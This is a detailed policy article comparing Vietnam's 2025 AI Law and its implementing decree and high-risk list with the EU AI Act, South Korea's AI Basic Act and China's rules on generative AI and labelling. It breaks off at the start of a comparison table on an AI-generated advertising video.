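# Vietnam's 2025 AI law compared with EU, South Korean and Chinese rules

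## What does Vietnam's AI law require, and which version were commentators judging?

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), governs the research, development, supply and use of AI systems in Vietnam. The National Assembly adopted it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and exempts only AI that serves national defence, security or cipher work. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *A Closer Look at Vietnam’s New AI Law* (2026), describes it as one of the earliest standalone AI statutes in Southeast Asia.

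Many readers abroad know the law through comparisons with the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 AI regulation, or with other Asian countries' rules. Some of those comparisons predate the law, because lawyers began writing about a draft in autumn 2025. The National Assembly passed a noticeably different text in December, and much of the practical detail came only between April and June 2026.

### Roles and risk levels

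The article numbers here follow VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government portal's English translation, which is labelled "for reference only".

An organisation's duties depend on what it does with a system. Under Article 3, a developer designs, trains or fine-tunes the system and controls the technical method. A provider puts the system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, and a deployer uses it in professional or commercial work. For a hypothetical tool that reads chest X-rays, the laboratory that trained the model is the developer, the company whose brand is on the tool is the provider, and the hospital using it is the deployer. If the hospital put its own name on the tool, it would also become a provider, even if it wrote none of the code.

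Article 9 sets three risk levels. A high-risk system can cause significant harm to life, health, legitimate rights and interests, public or national interests, or national security. A medium-risk system can confuse, influence or manipulate users because they cannot tell that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. A customer-service chatbot would likely qualify. This level is narrower than its name suggests because it does not cover moderate harm in general. All other systems are low-risk.

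Providers must classify their own systems by risk before putting them into use (Article 10). For a medium- or high-risk system, they must also compile a dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. A provider who cannot determine the risk level may ask the ministry for guidance. Deployers inherit the provider's classification, but if they change the system in a way that raises the risk, they must reclassify it with the provider.

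The provider gives notice rather than applying for permission. Under Decree No. 142/2026/ND-CP (Decree 142), the first detailed rules for applying the law, the provider makes a declaration and the portal automatically issues an identification code, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). If the authorities later find discrepancies or a dishonest declaration, they can demand reclassification or more documents, or suspend the system. Decree 142 also keeps some systems out of the upper two levels, including certain internal tools, office-support software and AI for games and films.

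### What each level costs

Article 11 sets separate transparency duties for providers and deployers. Providers must design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. They must also add a machine-readable marking to AI-generated audio, images and video, which is a hidden signal, such as metadata, that lets software recognise the content. Deployers must clearly notify the public when content, including text, could mislead people about whether events or persons are real. Imitations of a real person's face or voice need a visible label. Films and artworks may carry the label in a form that does not spoil the work.

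The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes into service and again after any significant change (Article 13). For systems on a special list, a registered or recognised outside body must carry out the assessment and certify the result. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire such a body.

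Article 14 sets most of the requirements that the check covers. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training and operating data, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. They must explain its purpose and workings to the authorities, but not its source code or detailed algorithms. Under Decree 142, how much they must do depends on the system's purpose, scale and risk, as Nam Dương explained in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, a reader Q&A in the newspaper Lao Động. Deployers must keep to the intended use and remain able to intervene. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, the provider also needs a commercial presence or authorised representative there.

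According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 requires a preliminary report within 72 hours for an urgent incident and within five working days for other serious incidents, with a follow-up report within 15 days. Under Article 29, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone ran it according to the rules, the deployer compensates the victim first and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. If the X-ray tool counted as high-risk, the hospital would pay before the company that sold it.

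The law is also an industrial policy. Seven articles cover risk levels and the resulting duties (Articles 9 to 15), while ten cover infrastructure, data, skills and support (Articles 16 to 25). The support includes a national AI development fund, vouchers for computing power and data, and help for small firms with the cost of conformity assessments. Article 21 creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test systems under supervision and may receive lighter duties. These ten articles also require important AI applications in essential sectors, as listed by the Prime Minister, to run on national AI infrastructure.

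Some of this is now under way. Viet Nam News reported 2030 targets that include an AI economy of around 6% of GDP and exports of about 5 billion US dollars (*National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced*, 2026). In October it described sandbox testing for Vietnamese generative AI systems that meet the conditions (*Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*, 2026).

### Five texts in about a year

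Vietnam's first binding rules on AI came in the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which the National Assembly passed in June 2025. That law had a chapter on AI and, as VietNamNet reported, required AI-generated products to be marked from 1 January 2026. Article 33 of the AI Law repeals Chapter IV of the earlier law and several clauses elsewhere in it. Tilleke & Gibbins describe the repealed provisions as most of the earlier law's AI-related content.

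According to an autumn 2025 article by Baker McKenzie, the ministry received the task of drafting the replacement in late August and published a draft in late September, with comments due by 20 October. The text kept changing during the consultation. *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO v2.0* (2025) is dated 6 October, and *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO v5.0* (2025) followed four days later with a wider scope clause that covered activities abroad affecting users or organisations in Vietnam. The enacted Articles 1 and 2 omit that wording and refer to AI activities "in Viet Nam", including those of foreign participants.

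On 21 November the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented a draft to the National Assembly that still had four risk levels, the top one being "unacceptable", as VietNamNet reported. Nineteen days later the Assembly adopted a law with three. The drafts that Baker McKenzie and VietNamNet described differ from the final text in other ways as well:

| Point | Drafts, September to November 2025 | AI Law as enacted |
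|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, with "unacceptable" at the top | Three (Article 9), with bans in a separate Article 7 |
| General-purpose AI models (models that can serve many different tasks) | Own set of duties in the September draft | No separate duties |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Banned without safeguards in the September draft | Not named among the bans |
| Fines | Share of revenue, up to 2% in the November draft | No amounts; left to the government |
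| High-risk systems already in use | Until 1 July 2029 in the September draft | Until 1 March or 1 September 2027 |

The ministry opened a consultation on the draft implementing decree on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The government issued it as Decree 142 on 30 April, and it took effect the next day, two months after the law itself. The government newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ reported the signing of the last of the five texts, Decision No. 33/2026/QD-TTg of 30 June (Decision 33), in *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026). Decision 33 lists 46 high-risk systems and took effect on 15 August. In Tilleke & Gibbins' reading, the high-risk duties apply only to systems on that list, so no system was certain to fall into the high-risk level during the law's first five and a half months.

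### Where things stand in December 2026

Most existing systems are still in their grace period. Article 35 gives systems in operation before 1 March 2026 until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance. They may keep running in the meantime unless the authority finds a risk of serious harm and orders a stop. Article 35 gives newer systems no extra time, but Decision 33 sets a separate compliance timetable for listed systems, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026).

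In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the portal had not launched and that no one had announced a formal alternative for submitting notices, though the duty to notify had applied since March. The ministry opened the portal on 28 August, as Báo Điện tử Chính phủ reported in *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). It takes risk classifications, incident reports and sandbox applications, and it publishes assessment results and how violations were handled.

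The rules on fines are less clear. Under Article 29, violators may face administrative sanctions, prosecution and claims for compensation, but the government is left to set the details of the administrative sanctions. Baker McKenzie noted at the draft stage that Vietnamese fines can't be enforced without a separate sanctioning decree. No such decree for the AI Law had been found as of early December 2026, though one may exist.

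Some related decrees are easy to mistake for it. Decree 330 of 19 August covers cybersecurity and personal data, according to GenK's *Mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính đối với hành vi* (2026). At the draft stage it was also meant to punish false content made with AI, Viet Nam News reported in *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) describes Decree 415, which covers science and technology, including breaches of sandbox rules. That decree may therefore apply to companies that test AI in a sandbox.

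Decree 401, on the digital technology industry, is the closest of the three and takes effect on 22 December. It caps fines at 200 million dong (roughly 8,000 US dollars) for organisations and half that for individuals (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số*, 2026). Báo Đầu Tư's *Phạt tới 200 triệu đồng nếu gian dối để hưởng chính sách* (2026) lists offences such as obstructing lawful technology work and using digital products for banned acts, but not failing to classify an AI system or to notify the ministry. Thái Hà's *Tất cả người dân trên cả nước chú ý quy định* (2026) mentions AI only in connection with companies that cheat in applications for data-centre incentives. Some overlap with the AI Law remains possible, since Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) carries the keyword "penalties for AI violations". For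 now, the ministry's strongest tools are probably those in the AI Law, such as suspension and recall.

### A guide to a law that nobody passed

The text changed so quickly that even commentary dated after the law's adoption may describe an earlier version. Vietnam Briefing, a site for foreign investors that also promotes compliance consultations, first published its guide to the law on 29 October 2025 and last updated it on 24 December, two weeks after adoption. The guide still describes a "four-tier risk classification system" headed by "unacceptable risk". According to the guide, high-risk AI is "subject to pre-market approval" with a mandatory government assessment, and penalties may be a percentage of global revenue.

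Article 9 has three risk levels, none of them called "unacceptable". The difference is partly one of arrangement, because Article 7 prohibits much of what the November draft put in that category, nearly item for item: deceptive simulations that cause serious harm, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and falsified content that threatens national security. The guide's other errors are more substantial. No government office approves high-risk systems in advance; the provider or an outside body does the conformity assessment. The guide also reports an explicit ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces, which Article 7 does not contain, and a 12-month grace period for every existing system, although hospitals and banks have 18 months.

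The page's errors are hard to spot because its passages on Articles 11 and 12 follow the enacted text. Whoever updated the page therefore seems to have added new paragraphs without removing the old ones.

Commentary published after the law took effect can also misstate which provisions apply. On 30 March 2026, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that the AI provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry "continue to apply alongside it", but Article 33 of the AI Law had already repealed most of them. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* correctly said that the AI Law replaces the earlier provisions.

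### Who the commentators are

Law firms wrote most of the early English-language commentary. They are usually careful with article numbers, but they also sell the compliance work that a new law creates, so they have little reason to tell clients that it will hardly affect them. Tilleke & Gibbins, for instance, advised businesses in January 2026 to start planning before the implementing decrees existed. Firms also have some reason to explain an unfamiliar law by comparing it with one their clients know. Rajah & Tann introduces the Vietnamese law by saying that it draws on the EU AI Act, as does *Vietnam's AI law now in force*, a Hogan Lovells notice (Aw, Pham and O'Leary, 2026).

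Industry associations want lighter duties for their members. BSA, the Software Alliance, which represents mostly US software companies, sent comments to two ministries on 12 February 2026, three days after the consultation on Decree 142 opened (BSA, 2026). The comments concern the drafts of the decree and of the high-risk list, so each objection needs checking against the final versions before being repeated as a criticism of the law in force.

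Academics aren't trying to attract clients, but journals publish slowly, so a paper that came out in 2026 may well analyse a draft from 2025. Vietnamese state-linked journals and newspapers are close to the institutions that wrote the rules. They are useful for dates, signatures and official reasoning, but much less useful for criticism. The government newspaper, for example, presented the portal's launch as saving businesses time and compliance costs.

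## How close is the law to the EU AI Act?

Most law firms that compared the two laws found them close. Baker McKenzie called the AI Law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU. Rajah & Tann wrote that Vietnam had "lifted" many of its concepts from the EU Act. Tilleke & Gibbins found the two "broadly aligned", with Vietnam's version simpler. Vy Ngo Nguyen Thao partly disagrees in MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*, arguing that Vietnam borrowed the EU's structure and terms without the institutions behind them.

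Vietnam's law resembles the EU AI Act in vocabulary and overall design, but much less in content. Their high-risk lists overlap only partly, and Vietnam permits some AI uses that the EU largely bans. Vietnam also has no duties specific to general-purpose models.

### Shared wording

Vietnam's AI Law and the EU AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same way. In VGP's translation of the AI Law and in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the EU Act, an AI system is machine-based, has varying levels of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU took most of that wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments follow, so the similarity is weaker evidence of EU influence than it seems.

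The roles are better evidence of similarity, since both laws define providers and deployers in nearly the same way. Vietnam's law adds a separate role of developer, but this changes little in practice because developers have few duties beyond responding to incidents, as Baker McKenzie noted.

### Risk levels and bans

Commentators usually count four risk levels in the EU Act (banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else) and three in Vietnam's law. Tilleke & Gibbins argue that Vietnam's separation of bans from risk levels makes classification clearer and enforcement more predictable, while the MediaLaws article argues that dropping the "unacceptable" level gives officials more discretion. The EU Act also puts its bans in a separate chapter, so the placement of the bans can't explain either effect, though their wording might.

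In practice, Vietnam probably requires more of ordinary chatbot providers than the EU does. Under the EU Act, the provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but doesn't have to file anything. In Vietnam, the same chatbot would probably be medium-risk, so the provider would also have to compile a dossier and notify the ministry.

Article 5 of the EU Act, as adopted in 2024, lists eight banned practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and predicting crimes from a person's profile alone. Vietnam's Article 7 mostly describes harms or refers to other laws. For example, it bans using AI to commit illegal acts and training AI on data in breach of privacy or copyright law. It also bans disabling human oversight and concealing information that the law requires a company to disclose. In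 the EU, these last two would normally be breaches of a duty rather than banned practices.

Both laws ban manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Despite its general wording, Vietnam's law is narrower on manipulation. It bans only the use of deceptive elements that simulate real people or events, and only when that use is intentional and systematic and causes serious harm. The EU ban also covers other manipulative techniques, and it can apply to those that distort people's behaviour even if nobody intended that effect.

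The sharpest contrast comes from the Vietnamese high-risk list. As translated in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it includes three kinds of system that the EU bans in whole or in part:

- Systems that monitor learners through facial recognition, gaze tracking or emotional data. The EU bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.
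- Real-time biometric identification at transport hubs, where officials act on the result without checking it. The EU bans police use of such systems in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person.
- Systems that classify people by ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures. The EU bans AI that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race or religious beliefs.

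Vietnam requires outside certification only for the last of these. Providers may assess the other two themselves. The law allows companies to sell and use systems on the list, but a particular use could still break Article 7, for instance by exploiting children's vulnerabilities.

### Two very different high-risk lists

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, and a separate rule covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Vietnam has a single list of 46 systems in six sectors.

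| Sector in Decision 33 | Systems | Need outside certification | Nearest EU treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 0 | Road traffic management is in Annex III; separate laws cover most vehicles and aircraft |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 | Decisions on public benefits are in Annex III |
| Education | 3 | 0 | Admissions, grading and exam monitoring are in Annex III |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | Medical-device law |
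| Banking | 2 | 0 | Credit scoring of individuals is in Annex III |
| Court proceedings | 1 | 1 | Biometric identification and AI that assists judges are in Annex III |

Of the 31 transport systems, 25 concern aircraft or airports, so aviation alone makes up more than half of the list. Some entries are very specific, such as AI that decides when and how much to refuel an aircraft, or AI that assigns boarding gates. The EU, by contrast, applies only a handful of the AI Act's articles to aircraft, cars, trains and ships, and leaves the detailed requirements to transport law (Article 2(2), in Osborne Clarke's text).

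Decision 33 has no entries for hiring and managing workers, migration, insurance pricing, emergency calls or elections, all of which appear in Annex III. It covers policing, another Annex III area, only through entries such as biometric identification at transport hubs. It also omits medical diagnosis. Its two healthcare entries cover surgical robots and machines that treat patients directly, so a tool that only reads chest X-rays would not be on the list. In the EU, such diagnostic software is usually a medical device that needs outside review, which makes it high-risk.

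Vietnam's law also covers some systems that the EU AI Act leaves out. These include AI that carries out high-value bank transactions without human approval, and self-study tools that draw on uncontrolled sources and reach many learners.

The lists also treat human review differently. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that many Vietnamese entries apply only if the AI's output decides the matter without meaningful human review. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) emphasizes that a system must meet the specific conditions in its entry. A company can therefore often take its system off the list by having a qualified person approve each decision. The EU Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

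These entries are hard to reconcile with the AI Law. Article 27 makes officials responsible for reviewing an AI system's output, but Decision 33 lists systems that approve or reject applications to the state without review by a competent authority. Article 1 of the decision says that using AI may not transfer officials' powers or responsibilities, but it does not explain how a fully automatic decision could satisfy that rule.

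### Who checks a high-risk system?

Baker McKenzie contrasted Vietnam's option of self-assessment with the EU's "more uniform third-party involvement". The MediaLaws article goes further and says Vietnam bypasses the outside assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems. The list in Decision 33 makes it possible to test the claim, but Baker McKenzie wrote before the decision existed, and the MediaLaws article doesn't discuss its contents.

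By a count of the assessment columns in LuatVietnam's translation, six of the 46 systems need outside certification. Four are in ethnic affairs and religion:

- final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic-policy support
- automatic suspension or recovery of benefits on suspicion of fraud
- automatic distribution of budget funds
- classification of people by ethnicity or religion

The other two are robotic systems that treat patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases.

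Providers may assess the remaining 40 themselves. These include every transport system, even AI that clears aircraft for take-off without a controller's approval. The AI Law adds no certification requirement for such AI, though aviation law may well have its own.

Article 43 of the EU Act also makes self-assessment the normal route for Annex III systems. In seven of the eight areas, including credit, employment and policing, the provider checks its own system without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs an outside body, known as a notified body, unless it has fully applied EU-recognised technical standards or common specifications.

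The claim is therefore wrong for most stand-alone software. For example, an automatic system for suspending welfare payments doesn't need outside certification under the EU Act, but it does in Vietnam if it falls under the ethnic-policy entry. The claim is more accurate for physical products and medical software, because EU product law often requires a check by a notified body, and that check then includes the AI requirements.

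### General-purpose models

A chapter of the EU Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to Baker McKenzie, these rules began to apply on 2 August 2025.

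In VGP's translation of the AI Law, general-purpose models appear only in Articles 16 and 18, as something the state should build and fund.

A foreign laboratory can still have duties under the AI Law. If it offers a chatbot in Vietnam under its own brand, it is the provider of an AI system and must meet the transparency rules. But if it only supplies the model behind a Vietnamese company's chatbot, it is at most a developer, whose duties arise mainly when something goes wrong. The EU would regulate the laboratory in both cases, as long as it places the model on the EU market.

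### Fines and liability

Vietnam's AI Law does not specify any fine amounts. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a banned practice is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of high-risk duties, it is 15 million euros or 3%, again whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. Baker McKenzie gave the EU maximum as 6% of global turnover, which was the figure in the European Commission's 2021 proposal.

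Lawyers disagree about whether Vietnam's law makes companies liable only when they are at fault. Baker McKenzie described the liability as fault-based, while Tilleke & Gibbins described it as strict, applying "even when the provider is fully compliant".

Article 29 contains both kinds. Its second clause makes deployers of high-risk systems strictly liable. A deployer avoids liability only if the victim intentionally caused all the damage, or in cases of force majeure or a state of emergency. Tilleke & Gibbins incorrectly wrote that this strict liability falls on the provider.

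The fault-based part is in the fourth clause, which covers hacking. The hacker is liable, and the provider or deployer shares liability only if it was at fault for letting the attack happen. Baker McKenzie's description fits this clause, but not the rule that a deployer pays even when it has complied.

A deployer that pays under the second clause can recover the money only "subject to any agreement between the parties", so who bears the final cost will depend largely on contracts. A large software company could write terms that leave a small hospital or bank with the cost.

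The EU sets out strict liability in a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts may presume this in some difficult cases. Vietnam's rule does not mention a defect. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss.

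The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Because that proposal was based on fault, Baker McKenzie's contrast between Vietnam and the EU's no-fault proposals fits the Product Liability Directive better.

### Which regime applies first?

The EU's bans have applied since February 2025, more than a year before Vietnam's AI Law took effect. But Vietnam's rules for high-risk systems probably apply earlier than the EU's.

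Baker McKenzie gave 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the EU's rules on high-risk systems and expected the two regimes to align around mid-2027. In July 2026, however, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that simplifies and delays parts of the Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal set the latest start dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should check these dates against the adopted regulation.

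If the dates hold, Vietnam's high-risk duties will apply before the EU's. Decision 33 keeps the AI Law's deadlines of 1 March and 1 September 2027 but extends them to listed systems that were running before 15 August 2026. Systems that start in the six months after 15 August have until 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. Vietnam would be about nine months ahead of the EU for most listed systems, and three months ahead for older systems in healthcare, education and finance.

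The gap is wider for older systems, because Vietnam gives them extra time but eventually requires all of them to comply. Under the EU Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are the main exception.

### A credit system under both laws

Suppose a Singapore company sells an AI system under its own brand to a bank in Hanoi and a bank in Frankfurt. The system scores loan applicants and approves or rejects their applications with no loan officer involved.

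In Vietnam, the system is high-risk if it makes the final decision, the bank acts on that decision without a credit officer's independent approval, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam. A system used only for small loans could therefore fall outside the list. In the EU, Annex III covers any system that assesses an individual's creditworthiness, whatever the size of the loan. It doesn't cover loans to companies, whereas the Vietnamese entry isn't limited to individuals.

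If the system is on Vietnam's list, the Singapore company may assess it without an outside body, but must notify the ministry and have a legal contact point in the country. It doesn't need a commercial presence or an authorised representative, because credit systems don't require outside certification. Decree 142 lets a data-protection impact assessment replace the classification dossier or form part of it, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, so the company may be able to reuse some existing paperwork.

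The EU Act applies to the company even though it is based in Singapore. The company may assess its own system in the EU too, but it must appoint an authorised representative there and register the system in a public database. The Frankfurt bank must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the AI's role in the decision.

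If the system wrongly rejects a borrower in Hanoi and causes a loss that Vietnamese civil law recognises, the bank pays first, even if it followed every rule. It can then seek reimbursement from the Singapore company, depending on their contract. A borrower in Frankfurt could not claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because the loss is purely financial, and would have to rely on other law.

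The Hanoi bank and its supplier have until 1 September 2027 if the bank started using the system before 15 August 2026, but only until 1 March 2027 if it started in October 2026.

Suppose both banks have a loan officer independently approve every decision. The Hanoi bank's system is then no longer on the high-risk list. Tilleke & Gibbins reads the law as imposing high-risk duties only on listed systems. If that is right, the conformity assessment and the contact point are no longer required, and the bank is probably no longer strictly liable. The Frankfurt bank's system remains high-risk because it still profiles applicants.

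## How does it compare with the rules of South Korea, China and ASEAN?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about five weeks before Vietnam's AI Law, and covers many of the same subjects. China regulates particular uses of AI, such as generative AI, but has no single AI law. ASEAN, the association of 11 Southeast Asian states to which Vietnam belongs, has only voluntary guides.

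Vietnam requires more checks than South Korea before a listed high-risk system goes into use. But unlike South Korea, it has no rules for the most powerful models. China goes further than either on labelling, because it makes online platforms check what people upload.

### What South Korea requires

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act covers AI developers and businesses that use AI. It also applies to foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea.

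Businesses must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. The Act defines high-impact AI as AI that can seriously affect life, safety or rights in certain listed areas, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, lending and school assessment. Anyone offering such a system must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, keep it under human oversight and document these measures.

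A separate article of South Korea's law covers the most powerful models. The criteria include training that took more than 10²⁶ calculations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The compute threshold is ten times the EU AI Act's. Companies whose models exceed it must identify, assess and reduce the models' risks. If a system is both high-impact and high-performance, both sets of duties apply, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

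A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about 662 million US dollars) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about 6.6 million dollars) in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in Korea

South Korea's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about 21,000 dollars, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The fine applies to companies that fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a representative, disobey a corrective order or refuse an inspection. The science ministry can fine a company for breaking the high-impact rules only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens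 safety.

Even these fines are mostly on hold for now. The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

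### Is Vietnam's law safer than South Korea's?

At a press conference in December 2025, Tran Van Son, deputy director of an institute under Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, said that the AI Law "ensures a higher safety level than South Korea's basic framework" (Le, 2026, *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*). His ministry had drafted the law, and neither Decree 142 nor the high-risk list existed when he spoke.

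The texts partly support Son. Vietnam requires a conformity assessment before anyone uses a high-risk system, while the Korean Act only expects companies to try to assess a high-impact system's effects on people's rights and to seek certification. Vietnam also bans some uses of AI, and the Korean Act has no list of bans. Vietnam requires a notice to the ministry even for an ordinary customer-service chatbot if it counts as medium-risk. It also makes the deployer of a high-risk system pay for damage even when the deployer followed the rules, whereas the Korean Act leaves compensation to general law.

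The claim fails for the most powerful models, because the AI Law contains no compute threshold and no duty to test such models for serious risks. The claim is also weaker where Vietnam's high-risk list is narrow. For example, an AI system that screens job applicants can be high-impact in South Korea, but no entry in Decision 33 covers hiring.

South Korea also has stricter rules for large foreign companies. A foreign chatbot company with two million daily users each in South Korea and Vietnam, but no office in either, would need a representative in South Korea because of its size. In Vietnam, it would need one only if its system required outside certification, which a general chatbot doesn't.

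Trang, in *Vietnam Is The First South East Asian Country*, called Vietnam's approach "more cautious" than South Korea's, mainly because the AI Law leaves penalties to later decrees. Trang worried that Korean fines could discourage start-ups. This view conflicts less with Son's than it seems to, because Son was discussing safety and Trang the risk to companies. Fines are a weak basis for ranking the two laws because the Korean maximum is low and Vietnam has not yet set its own.

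Son's claim therefore holds for the 46 kinds of system on Vietnam's list, at least as the rules are written. There is little evidence yet about results, because South Korea has barely begun to enforce its Act and most older systems in Vietnam don't have to comply until 2027.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not AI that a company builds or uses without offering it to the public. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, uphold "core socialist values" and stop illegal output when they discover it. Under Article 9, they are responsible as producers of online content for what their services generate.

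Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials test a chatbot before accepting the filing, so filing works much like getting a licence. Vietnam's procedure is lighter, because the portal issues a code automatically and officials check afterwards.

The two countries also focus on different systems. A public chatbot needs a security assessment in China but would probably be medium-risk in Vietnam. AI that decides when to refuel an aircraft is on Vietnam's high-risk list, but China's generative AI measures don't cover it.

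One Chinese business outlet covered the AI Law without mentioning these rules. Zhang (2026), in *Vietnam’s Law on Artificial Intelligence Comes into Force*, told Chinese companies that the law "clearly draws on" the EU AI Act. Zhang also warned that companies with financial or medical AI would have to set up a subsidiary or joint venture in Vietnam, or employ a local executive as legal representative.

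That overstates the requirement. Even for systems that need outside certification, Article 14 of the National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets foreign providers appoint an authorised representative instead of setting up a commercial presence. Decision 33, issued after Zhang wrote, requires certification for only one of its four banking and healthcare entries. Foreign providers of systems under the other three need only a contact point.

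### Labels in China and Vietnam

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies that run AI services to add two kinds of label to AI-made content. The first is a label people can see or hear, which on a video must appear in the opening frame and near the player. The second is hidden in the file's metadata, where it identifies the content as AI-made and names the service that made it. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must first get the user to accept responsibility for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months.

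Platforms then have to check the metadata of posts. If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform adds its own visible notice. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the notice says it may be. If the platform only finds other traces of AI, the notice says AI use is suspected. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label.

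Vietnam instead makes the provider responsible for the hidden label and the deployer responsible for the visible one. Providers can choose the technique. Tilleke & Gibbins mention metadata and digital signatures, and VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) also lists watermarks and fingerprints, which let software match a file to a known original.

Deployers can also choose what a label looks like, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). But people must see or hear the label no later than when they reach the content, as Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* explains. The label can be in a caption, on the platform's interface or in a spoken announcement. When several companies work on the same content, whoever makes or edits it must pass on the necessary information, and whoever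 releases it to the public must label it.

Decree 142 exempts edits that only improve technical quality, such as sharpening a picture. It also exempts AI help with spelling, summaries or translation if the meaning stays the same, as well as content that never leaves the organisation.

It isn't certain when all deployers must start labelling. VCI Legal wrote that the duty applied as soon as Decree 142 took effect on 1 May 2026, with no grace period. But the AI Law gives older systems a grace period and makes no exception for labels, so deployers of those systems can probably wait until 2027, though labelling now is safer.

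Vietnam's law, China's rules and the EU AI Act all combine hidden and visible labels, and the EU Act also splits the work between provider and deployer much as Vietnam's law does. The similarity between Vietnamese and Chinese labelling therefore doesn't show that Vietnam's drafters used the Chinese rules.

### One video under three sets of rules

Suppose an advertising agency uses an online video generator to make a realistic clip of a famous singer recommending a phone. The singer has agreed to this. The agency downloads the clip and posts it on a social network.

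| Task | Vietnam | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
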